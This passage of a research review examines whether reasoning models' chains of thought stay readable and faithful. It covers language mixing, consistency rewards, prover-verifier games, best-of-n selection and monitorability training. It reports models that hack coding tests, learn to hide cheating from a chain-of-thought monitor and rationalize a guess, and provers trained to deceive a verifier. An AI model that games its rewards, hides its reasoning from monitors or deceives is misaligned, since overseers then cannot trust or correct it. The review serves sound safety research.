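| Qwen2.5-32B | Pre-training | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B (newer) | Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 29.2% |

Even in QwQ-32B-Preview, only about 4% of the tokens were in a language other than Chinese, and English prompts led to mixing just 0.6% of the time. In another model, mixing increased during reinforcement learning, and mixed responses did better than single-language responses to the same problems.

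Many of the language switches are sensible. For example, QwQ-32B-Preview used the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about division by zero. The word takes one token, while its two Chinese equivalents take two each and are more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute". When it was stuck, it sometimes switched to English altogether, though it often still failed.

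Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested 15 languages and found that models mixed languages in their reasoning most when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. Given Arabic prompts, one model reasoned in a mixture of Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. They measured mixing by the entropy of the languages used, which is zero when every line is in the same language. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.39 on college mathematics. Final answers mostly stayed in the prompt's language.

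The reasoning a model imitates also affects the language it reasons in. According to *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a model finetuned on English reasoning wrote at least 92.5% of its sentences purely in English for each of four languages tested. When it mixed languages, it was mostly quoting phrases from the question to reason about them.

Odd uses of English words are harder to count than switches of language. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites research by Schoen and colleagues in which advanced reasoning models used words in ways people find unnatural. It also cites an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents that prints "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original reasoning. Google, by contrast, describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation",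 though harder to monitor than its earlier models' reasoning. The leading companies define and measure legibility differently, so their reports don't show which model's reasoning has drifted furthest from ordinary English.

### Does the model need the odd text?

To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues forced QwQ-32B-Preview to respond to Chinese prompts only in Chinese. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, though some of that loss may come from the method, which makes the model continue from words it would not otherwise have produced. The same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam, so the model also switches to English when staying in Chinese would work better. When the researchers used a small classifier to control switching based on the model's internal activity, accuracy rose by 2.92 points.

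The choice of language seems to affect accuracy more than mixing languages does. Wang and colleagues gave models logic puzzles in Hindi and restricted which scripts they could reason in. Using only the Latin alphabet improved accuracy by a relative 44% to 115%, while using only Hindi's own script gave the worst results. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters did no better than allowing one of them. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that removing a reward for language consistency raised accuracy, but the model then responded to every question in English. More recent evidence that mixing itself helps is weak. In *x1* (2026), responses with more mixing than before brought a net gain of 0.26% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 0.21% for responses with less.

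Translation can make English reasoning readable to a Hindi speaker, and a monitor that knows English can read it directly. Ordinary words used in unusual senses are harder to interpret, because no dictionary lists those senses and a translator may supply a sensible meaning unrelated to how the model used the word.

### Rewarding one language

DeepSeek dealt with the mixed English and Chinese of R1-Zero by adding a reward when it trained R1:

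language reward = words in the target language / all words

*DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company added the share of words in the target language directly to the other rewards. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a right answer after a chain with 80% of its words in the target language earns 1.8 in total, while a wrong answer after a chain entirely in that language earns 1. Mixing languages therefore increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than the share of foreign words. If 4% of the words are foreign, a gain of 5.6 percentage points would be enough.

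That may be one reason why the reward didn't eliminate language mixing. Li and colleagues found mixing in 27.1% of R1's responses to Chinese problems, although it made up only 0.38% of the tokens. They found it in only 10.9% of R1-Zero's responses, which conflicts with DeepSeek's account. They suggest the conflict may arise because their test always picked the model's most likely next token.

In DeepSeek's comparison, the language consistency reward left performance on mathematics about the same and slightly reduced performance on coding. The reward is also fairly safe to apply to the chain of thought, because a model can't increase it by leaving out a plan to cheat. But it only counts words in the target language, so English words in a meaningless order or with private meanings would still earn the full reward.

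### Readable examples

DeepSeek also gave R1 examples of clear reasoning before reinforcement learning. The researchers collected chains from R1-Zero and kept those that were readable and led to right answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, and a language model used these as a guide for rewriting more. It also translated each chain into the language of the question. People then checked the results. The table shows accuracy at several stages:

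| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the readable examples | After the next round of reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

DeepSeek attributes the early losses to the small number of examples. The final model beat R1-Zero on AIME and programming but still scored lower on the other two tests. The later stages added so much other training that readers can't tell from the table how much of the remaining gap is due to readability.

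The examples made the reasoning more appealing without making it more faithful. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", because users find that more engaging. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style "may elicit unwarranted trust". No model had reasoned in the form shown in the rewritten chains, either. R1 may learn to depend on such text when it writes its own, but the examples can't ensure that.

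### Writing for a weaker reader

An earlier approach trains a model to write solutions that a much weaker model can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first shows why this might be useful. The OpenAI researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

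The researchers then set up a game between two models. The verifier, which in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the other model's computing power, estimates whether a solution is correct. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it should be right and convincing, and in the sneaky role it should be wrong and convincing. The game has several rounds:

1. A new verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
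2. The prover practises both roles against this verifier.
3. Its new solutions, including the deceptive ones, go into the training data for the next verifier.

The prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for that problem. If the score is 0.8 above average, a helpful prover earns 0.8 for a right answer and −0.8 for a wrong one. A sneaky prover earns the opposite. Any solution with a below-average score earns −1, so the prover always has to be convincing.

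Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, even though no people took part in the training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, while one as large as the prover did not become more robust and left the solutions hard to read.

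This training makes errors easier to find, which isn't the same as making the reasoning faithful. Kirchner and colleagues say that their definition of legibility ignores how the prover reasoned. In the example of the northernmost city, the verifier should learn to reject the argument about snow, because it leads to a wrong answer. But if the professor had guessed Rome, the model could copy the guess, add a neat argument from latitude and earn the full reward. The method also needs problems with known answers.

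### Scoring readability

Developers need to measure readability to notice when it declines. Emmons and colleagues have a judge model apply their scales for legibility and coverage, using only difficult problems that the model solved. Easy problems might not require written reasoning, and failed attempts are often confused for reasons unrelated to readability. Their instructions to the judge include graded examples about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4:

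| Chain of thought before the answer 5 | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Applies Pythagoras' theorem and shows each step | 4 | 4 |
| Says only that it must take the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Gives the complete reasoning in German, though the question was in English | 0 | 4 |
| Describes clouds shaped like the numbers in the calculation | 2 | 2 |
| Works out 5 correctly, then rejects it in favour of an invented law that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

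The last chain gets full marks even though it ends by rejecting the answer the model gave. The scores measure whether the necessary reasoning is present and readable, not whether the model used it.

The researchers tested the judge by deliberately damaging good chains of thought. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut the legibility score to 50% or less of full marks, and deleting important steps lowered the coverage score. They then scored five models from 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five averaged at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage. A different judge gave one of them, Qwen3-235B, about 94% for both.

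Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish a legibility score of this kind for every major model, and Google already does. Emmons and colleagues advise against using the scores as a reward, since a model could then learn to write whatever the judge scores highly. They also note that the judge's ability affects coverage. A strong judge may treat a missing step as too obvious to write down, even when an ordinary reader couldn't follow the reasoning without it.

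### What readers conclude

People can follow every sentence of a chain and still misunderstand how it works. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with 80 native English speakers with university degrees. Each participant answered 50 questions about chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for school mathematics problems. A question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, and the participant had to pick the one whose removal would make the model write something different in place of the target.

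Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a scientific background nor more time on a question affected accuracy. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 37.8% for R1's chains and 20.9% for Qwen's, which is worse than guessing.

Levy and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't take reasoning text at face value. That is fair, but their test may understate how well readers understand the text. In one question, James runs sprints of 60 metres, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Many readers would choose the candidate sentence that states this distance. Theectual correct choice is a sentence in which the model says it will break the problem down, because the model starts a different step without it. If the sentence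 about the distance is removed, the model still writes the target, because the problem itself gives the number. The test therefore measures whether people can predict what the model would write next, not whether they know where it got its facts.

Models also have difficulty telling which reasoning steps matter when they see only the text. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) used harder mathematics problems that the models could rarely solve without reasoning. They counted a step as important if removing it stopped the model from reaching the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the chains, classified steps correctly at most 60% of the time, while classifiers that used the reasoning model's internal activity reached at least 80%. The labelling method also used the model's internals, which could favour those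 classifiers, although the researchers ran a check with other labels.

These tests require more of readers than the usual measures of plausibility. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that researchers mostly ask people to rate explanations or compare them with one written by a person. A rating can't show whether the reader has understood what the model did, and a comparison with a single human explanation penalises good explanations that differ from it.

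### One text for the model, another for the reader

Some proposals avoid the conflict between usefulness and readability by using two separate texts. The first is the reasoning, which only has to lead to good answers and isn't trained to look good. The second explains the answer to people. To avoid the legibility tax, Kirchner and colleagues suggest following an unconstrained chain of thought with a separate proof that the answer is correct. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) raises the possibility of letting a model reason in any language and translating the result for the user.

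When training R1, DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but based the harmlessness reward on both the reasoning and the summary. To make training examples, DeepSeek also had another model rewrite R1-Zero's chains of thought as readable solutions. It instructed that model to stay faithful to the chain, add no steps or conclusions, and not try to solve the problem itself.

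The separation works only if the reward for the second text does not change the first. When one network writes both, training it to produce pleasant explanations can also make its reasoning look more pleasant, as the experiments on output supervision showed. Using two networks, a reasoner and a presenter, avoids this if only the presenter learns from readers' reactions. If the reasoner learned from them too, it would still learn to write whatever leads to a well-liked presentation.

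How much this solves depends on whether the reader can check the answer. Someone who can check the proof of a mathematical answer can ignore the reasoning that led to it. For other readers, the presentation adds a second possible gap, because the reasoning may omit something that influenced the answer and the presentation may then omit part of the reasoning. If each passes on 90% of the important influences it receives, only 81% reach the reader.

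Suppose the reasoner writes "Rome by latitude, but prof says B, go B" in its notes on the northernmost city. A presenter that people reward for convincing explanations could turn this into the argument about snow. This second gap, between the notes and the presentation, is easier to inspect than the first because both sides are text. An auditor can compare the two as long as the developer keeps the notes and they stay readable. If they become unreadable, the auditor has to rely on another model's translation, which may not be faithful either.

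OpenAI's confessions, introduced in 2025, use the second text for a narrower purpose. After answering, the model writes a report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer. Admitting to cheating therefore doesn't lower the model's reward, whereas it did under the penalties that taught models to cheat silently. In OpenAI's tests, a version of GPT-5 Thinking often confessed when its answer had been dishonest or had hidden a shortcoming, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

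The method relies on the truth being the easiest thing for the model to report, and on a judge that can recognise an honest confession. If the judge can't detect a cheat, a false report of good behaviour earns as much reward as an admission. Like other explanations written after the answer, a confession can describe misconduct accurately without making the reasoning that led to the answer any more faithful.

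## Can faithful reasoning be selected instead of trained?

Developers can also leave a model as it is and select from what it produces. They can sample several chains of thought for a question and keep the best one, filter examples for a training set, or choose a way of posing the task that leads to more faithful reasoning. Selection can raise the share of faithful chains that people see, but only if the model sometimes writes them. It also relies on a faithfulness score, and every such score has flaws.

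### The best of eight

In best-of-n selection, the model writes n chains for the same question, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Hase and Potts count a chain as faithful if it lets the simulator predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question. With general changes, about 75% of single chains are typically faithful before their training. When the model writes eight chains, at least one is faithful for about 85% of questions.

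If every chain had an independent 75% chance of being faithful, all eight would be unfaithful on only about one question in 65,000. The actual rate is 15%, so unfaithful chains must cluster on particular questions, where more sampling probably won't help much. A selector could achieve at most 85%, because Hase and Potts could compare each prediction with the model's actual answer to the changed question. A selector without that answer would sometimes pick the wrong chain.

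### Scoring chains with FACT-E

Models tend to approve of their own reasoning when asked to rate it. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, try to avoid this bias by having the model compare two pieces of its own writing. They score each candidate chain as follows:

1. The model judges several times whether the chain leads to the right answer. Its average confidence, counting each "no" as zero, is the consistency score, C. Chains with a C of zero drop out.
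2. The researchers split the chain in two and have the model write a new second half with a deliberate error, such as a wrong operation or a contradiction. The model then chooses between the original second half and the faulty one. They repeat this for other split points and kinds of error. F is the share of comparisons that the original wins.
3. The final score is F × C, and the chain with the highest score wins.

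One question asked for the missing leg of a right triangle in which sin D is 0.7 and the leg opposite D is 7. A chain that correctly found √51 scored 0.998, while one that mistook the missing leg for the hypotenuse and answered 10 scored 0. Another question asked for 1 raised to a very large power. A chain that gave the right answer but included the irrelevant rule that any number to the power of 0 is 1 scored only 0.596.

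Sun and colleagues tested four models on three sets of questions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MATH-500 was 78.7% with a single chain, 82.8% with a simpler method that combines several sampled answers, and 86.6% with FACT-E. Across the twelve combinations of model and question set, FACT-E beat the simpler method in eight, tied in one and lost in three. A version of FACT-E that uses less compute by checking only three random split points beat the full version in six combinations and lost in six, so checking every step brought no clear benefit.

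These are gains in accuracy, and FACT-E's "faithfulness" measures only whether the written steps are correct and follow from one another, not whether the answer came from them. The model may have used the irrelevant rule about powers of 0 to reach its answer, in which case FACT-E lowered the chain's score for reporting it. Selecting tidy, well-connected arguments makes reasoning more plausible, but may or may not make it more faithful.

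### How hard selection pushes

Selection is a form of optimisation, so it can exploit a flawed score just as training can. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected responses and the model's usual ones:

divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For eight samples, the limit is 2.08 − 0.88, or about 1.2 nats. Earlier papers treated the formula as exact, but the actual divergence can be much smaller. If a model has only two possible responses and they are equally likely, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats however many samples it draws.

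Best-of-eight selection also can't make any response more than eight times as likely, because it can only choose from the eight responses the model generates. In the earlier example of a penalised model, silent cheating grew from 2% of attempts to 78% in three rounds of training. If a developer instead picked the best of eight attempts from the original model, using a score that always ranks silent cheating first, they would pick silent cheating about 15% of the time. Training can go further because each round starts from the results of the last.

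However, even a small push can be too much for a bad score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had one large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected responses with the smaller models and measured true quality with the large one. As n grew, true quality rose and then fell, following this curve:

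true quality = d × (α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence

The constants α and β depend on the score. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, quality peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, so taking the best of eight is safe. If β is 0.5, quality peaks at 1 nat, and eight samples are slightly too many.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model than selection does for a similar improvement. At the same score from the flawed reward model, though, the two methods produced similar true quality, so the smaller divergence doesn't prove that selection is safer. The main protection selection offers is that developers usually stop after a few samples.

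*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares the problem to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the winning chain's score often overstates its quality. In a simple case where scoring errors are normally distributed and vary as much as true quality does, half of the winner's apparent advantage comes from error. The paper offers a way to find the number of samples at which true quality peaks, but it needs examples with known true quality, which nobody has for faithfulness.

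Drawing more samples can't make up for a score based on too few human comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models true quality as normally distributed and shows that the gain from selection is limited both by the divergence between the selected samples and the model's original outputs and by the number of human comparisons behind the score. With eight samples, the divergence limits the improvement to at most about 1.6 standard deviations. In the paper's experiments, the best achievable gain grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

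Combining two scores, as FACT-E does, can also compound their errors. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies selectors that use one imperfect score to decide which responses are acceptable and another to choose among them. Errors in the first score let bad responses through, and errors in the second can then cause one of them to be selected. In FACT-E, the same model produces both scores, so a misconception about the question could affect both.

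### Pruning examples for training

Selected chains can also serve as examples for a model to imitate. When Sun and colleagues put five chains chosen by FACT-E in the prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions rose from 49.6% to 63.4%, though three other models gained at most one percentage point.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, select individual steps as well as whole chains. They first keep only chains that lead to the right answer, which they call sufficient. They then test whether each step is necessary:

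1. They replace the step with an alternative and have a model continue from there several times, without reusing the original content.
2. Another model scores each new chain from 0 to 1 for whether it is coherent and reaches the right answer.
3. The step's score is 1 minus the average of these scores. The step stays if its score is above a threshold.

If one of four new chains succeeds fully and the others fail, the step scores 0.75. If all four succeed, it scores 0 and the researchers cut it.

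Pruning shortened DeepSeek-R1's chains on MATH-500 from 829 words to 215 on average, while accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.6%. That rise is hard to interpret because the pruning procedure uses the right answer. A better test is what happens when other models learn from the results. The researchers finetuned three small models on 1,229 pruned chains, which people had also checked, and compared them with models finetuned on the unpruned versions. The table gives accuracy and average length on MATH-500:

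| Model | Before finetuning | After unpruned chains | After pruned chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76.4%, 1,442 words | 81.6%, 1,457 words | 78.2%, 912 words |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 84.6%, 1,325 words | 82.8%, 1,446 words | 91.7%, 1,041 words |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 85.8%, 1,744 words | 59.8%, 2,043 words | 86.7%, 1,031 words |

On the harder problems of AIME 2025, finetuning on pruned chains shortened the models' reasoning by 26% to 59% without changing accuracy. The experiments didn't test whether finetuning also made the reasoning more faithful.

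### Does a pruned chain still describe what the model did?

A pruned chain shows a short route to the answer, which may not be the route the model took. One of the researchers' examples asks for 99² + 99 + 1. Suppose the model computes 99² = 9,801, then adds 99 and 1 to get 9,901. If someone removes the first step, the model may instead compute 99² + 99 as 99 × 100 and still get 9,901. The test would then mark the first step as unnecessary, even though the original answer came from it, because the test only measures whether the model can reach the answer without that step.

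The result also depends on which model writes the continuations. In one version of the method, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original chains and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the continuations. A step could therefore be cut because V3 could do without it, even if R1 could not.

Pruning may even remove statements about what influenced the model, which a monitor needs. Suppose a professor correctly guesses that Rome is the northernmost city, and the model writes that it trusts the professor before adding an argument from latitude. The argument is enough to reach Rome, so pruning could remove the sentence about the professor as redundant. A model trained on many chains pruned this way could learn to leave out what influenced it. This prediction is based on how the method works, and the researchers didn't test it.

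Keeping only chains with right answers can also mislead developers about which model is more faithful. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) compares a reference model with 39,999 hypothetical models. When faithful reasoning almost never succeeded without a shortcut, 40.6% of these models were less faithful than the reference overall but looked more faithful once wrong answers were removed. When faithful reasoning succeeded 5% of the time without a shortcut, this happened with 3.6% of them. This error is therefore most likely on problems that are almost too hard for the models.

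### Breaking the question into parts

Developers can also choose how the model works through a question. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, compared three formats. The first was an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, chain-of-thought decomposition, the model wrote and answered a series of smaller questions in one continuous text. In the third, factored decomposition, it answered each smaller question in a separate conversation that didn't include the original question.

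For example, one question asked whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model asked when each band formed, got the answers 1996 and 2004, and used them to answer yes. The table shows averages over 1,200 questions from four collections:

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
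| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Factored decomposition lowered accuracy by about 4 points, but made the answer depend more on the reasoning and less on the user's suggestion. The separate conversations seem to have protected the answer from the suggestion, since decomposition in one continuous text did worse than an ordinary chain of thought. In the example of the northernmost city, the model would look up each latitude without seeing the professor's guess. It could still follow the professor when combining the results, but a reader would see that the answer contradicted the latitudes.

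With this method, the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, then repeated them without getting an answer. The evidence is old and comes from a single model. The researchers also used a model of human preferences to choose the best of five samples in every format, which may have favoured convincing reasoning.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggested that training could reduce the loss of accuracy, and later research has mostly turned from prompts to training. The Markovian method of Viteri and colleagues, for example, trains a model to answer without seeing the question. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) returns to changing the structure of the reasoning, by putting the same steps in different valid orders. The order in which two Qwen models naturally wrote the steps ranked around the middle for both faithfulness and efficiency. Better orders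 were therefore available, but the paper uses this result as a reason to finetune the model to write them itself.

### Selection compared with training

Selection needs no training run, but it takes extra computation for every question. Best-of-eight selection requires generating seven extra chains per question and scoring the candidates. If the version of FACT-E that uses less compute includes all five kinds of error that Sun and colleagues describe, it needs 15 new continuations, 15 comparisons and three judgements for each candidate. Hase and Potts's training on general changes samples 16 chains for each of 1,000 questions in up to six rounds, or 96,000 chains at most. Counting only these samples, best-of-eight selection exceeds that maximum after about 14,000 questions. Hase and Potts's smallest training experiment with cues cost only about $6.25 and took two and a half hours.

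Selecting among finished chains doesn't change the model, so the model can't learn to exploit the score. The developer can also inspect the rejected chains and see how often the model reasons badly, which training may hide. These advantages disappear if the developer then trains the model on the selected chains. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) ranks sampled chains with a faithfulness metric and trains on pairs of better and worse ones. Training on high-scoring chains can also strengthen traits that merely correlate with a high score. When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning alone, the average chain grew from 137 to 187 words, probably because longer chains tended to score better.

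Selection and training differ most when none of the samples is faithful, which is likely if a model almost never mentions the cues it follows. Training can still use faithful examples from other sources, such as a model that rewrites the unfaithful reasoning. In Hase and Potts's typical figures, rewriting succeeds for half of the 15% of questions without a faithful sample, which raises the share with a usable example to 92.5%. A selector can only return the best of the unfaithful chains or, if it requires a minimum score, pass the question to a person.

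## How would we know that a training method achieved both?

A score used to select or train chains of thought is no longer an independent test of them. If the score rises, the model may have become more faithful, or it may only have learned an easier way to score well. When Yu and colleagues rewarded a model for depending on its reasoning, the measured dependence rose, but one of the resulting chains consisted mostly of unexplained numbers. To show that a method made reasoning both plausible and faithful, we therefore need tests that were not used in training, and people to read the reasoning.

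### Cheaper ways to a higher score

| How the score can rise | Why it misleads | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning gets longer | More text gives a monitor more chances to find something | Train another model for length alone and compare |
| The reasoning contains a copy of the answer | The monitor is really reading the answer | Delete the copies and score again |
| The model confesses to every influence | It catches all real influences without telling them from harmless ones | Include cues that had no effect |
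| The reasoning suits one judge | Another reader may learn nothing from it | Use other judges, and people |
| The model misbehaves less | The monitor has less to miss | Count the missed cases and compare like with like |

Routine confessions are harder to detect when a model follows cues more often. Turpin and colleagues' models ended up following cues at least 99% of the time, so a sample of 1,000 responses would contain at most ten in which the model did not follow the cue, which is too few to test for false confessions.

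### Length, copies and judges

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues tried several of these checks on a method that rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. To test the effect of length, they took the programming model that had learned to avoid a monitor's alarms and rewarded it only for writing more reasoning. They chose versions whose chains averaged 233 tokens, close to the repaired model's 237. The monitor caught 3.9% of the hacks in these versions and 37.4% in the repaired model. In a longer run, the length-trained model padded its reasoning with copies of its program, which accounted for almost all of the monitor's detections.

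When the researchers compared only chains of 61 to 150 tokens, the monitor caught 2.1% of hacks before the repair and 32.0% after it. On the three collections of harmful requests, monitoring improved while the chains became shorter. The length reward made one monitor 3 to 5 percentage points less accurate there than with the original model. Length matters more in the experiment on shortened reasoning, where the length reward did about as well as the main method. In that experiment, the combined score for legibility and coverage rose by 0.18 points across all chains, but by 0.10 among chains of similar length.

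In the programming experiment, 34.7% of the repaired model's chains contained a copy of the answer. Anwar and colleagues deleted the copies, left the programs unchanged and ran the monitor again, and its recall fell only from 37.4% to 35.6%. On chains that had never contained a copy, the monitor caught 223 of 816 hacks (27.3%), compared with 1.4% for the damaged model. The control is less complete on the science and mathematics questions, because the detector there looked for the whole final response and would have missed a reworded or partial answer.

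The reward does little to discourage copying. On 50 science questions, the researchers replaced a trained model's reasoning with its bare answer and recalculated the reward. The answer alone earned 0.103 nats per token of output, the original reasoning 0.100, and the reasoning followed by the answer 0.105. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each figure. Dropping the reasoning would therefore barely change a model's reward, so developers who use this reward need to keep checking for copying.

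To check that the gains didn't depend on one judge, the researchers had three models from different companies score the same repaired and unrepaired chains. The average gains were 0.18, 0.19 and 0.19 points on the 0-to-4 scale. None of the judges was used in training, so the model had little opportunity to overfit to them. Methods that train against a particular simulator need this check more, especially since explanations that help a weak simulator can mislead a strong one. Agreement between language models doesn't replace evaluation by human readers, because the models may share preferences.

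### Better monitoring without more influence

On the harmful requests, monitoring improved even though the measured causal influence of the reasoning did not rise. It improved largely because the model less often planned to comply and then did not.

Before training on HarmBench, one of the collections, such plans accounted for 93% of the monitor's false alarms. After training, the false-alarm rate fell from 54.1% to 24.0%. A judge model also found that the share of answers matching the decision in the reasoning rose by 9.3 and 6.5 percentage points on two of the collections and did not change on the third.

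Anwar and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a gain in faithfulness. It may be one under the 2020 definition, since the text now more accurately describes what the model is about to do. But the stricter standard requires the answer to depend on the text, and this result is not a gain by that standard, because a model could decide to refuse while reading the request and then write reasoning that agrees with its decision. The measure also tracked only whether the answer was safe, so it would miss an influence on anything else in the answer.

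In the programming experiment, influence and agreement rose together. The judge found that the program matched the reasoning in 6.8% of cases before the repair and 78.6% afterwards. The monitor caught 65 of the repaired models' 88 hacks that matched their reasoning, but only 6 of the 56 that contradicted it. This is better evidence that the reasoning itself had become more informative.

### Clearer reasoning or fewer hacks?

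Even in the programming experiment, clearer reasoning accounts for less than half of the fall in undetected hacks. These are the figures for every 1,000 programs:

| | Hacks | Share the monitor catches | Hacks it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 863 | 1.4% | 851 |
| After the repair | 266 | 37.4% | 167 |

The monitor misses 684 fewer hacks after the repair, mostly because there are fewer hacks to catch. If the number of hacks had fallen to 266 but the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of them, it would have missed 262. The change in behaviour therefore accounts for 589 of the 684, or 86%, and better detection of the remaining hacks accounts for the other 14%.

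The split depends on which change is counted first. If the monitor had started catching 37.4% of hacks while the model still produced 863, it would have missed 540. The fall from 540 to 167 would then be due to changed behaviour, which would account for 55% of the total fall in missed hacks. Behaviour accounts for more than half of the fall in either order, and neither order is more correct because the effects of the two changes multiply.

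The drop in cheating was only partly an improvement. Hacks fell by 597, while correct programs rose by 374 and programs that failed in other ways rose by 223. Counting only missed hacks would favor training without the penalty, which had just 49 per 1,000 programs, but 686 per 1,000 failed in other ways.

When a model cheats less, its remaining hacks are also harder to compare with the earlier ones, because the hacks it stopped producing might all have been hard to detect. Anwar and colleagues therefore looked at problems on which both the damaged and the repaired model had produced at least one hack. On these problems, the monitor caught 37.8% of the repaired model's hacks and less than 2% of the damaged model's. So detection did improve, though this explains the smaller part of the result.

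Training without the penalty stopped the customer-support model from denying defects, and the monitor's accuracy reached 100%. Because there were no lies left to detect, that score doesn't show how well the monitor would catch one.

### Training on one test and measuring the others

Another way to check whether a gain is more than a learned trick is to train on one test of faithfulness and measure the result with others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* presents FaithMATE, a framework for doing this. The researchers sampled 40 chains for each question, scored them for faithfulness with one test, and trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.

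They used models from Google, Alibaba and Meta with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on school science and LogiQA on logic. Five of the six tests are contextual, meaning they work with the prompt and the reasoning. Four of these edit the reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing it with dots or paraphrasing it. The fifth, CC-SHAP, compares which words of the question influenced the answer with which influenced the reasoning. The sixth is parametric, meaning it changes the model's weights to make it unlearn a reasoning step. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so they trained on the other five tests, producing 60 models in all.

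Training usually raised the score it aimed at, in 26 of 30 cases with imitation and 29 of 30 with preferences. The gains carried over to other tests less reliably:

| Trained on | Measured with | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| An editing test | The other editing tests | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| An editing test | CC-SHAP | 42 of 48 (88%) |
| An editing test | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Unlearning | Editing tests and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |

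If training on one test had no effect on another, about half of the cases would improve by chance. Training on one editing test therefore improved scores on the others only moderately. Two of the tests seem to conflict, since training on planted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. This is probably because the paraphrasing test rewards a model for keeping its answer when the text changes, while the other editing tests reward it for changing its answer.

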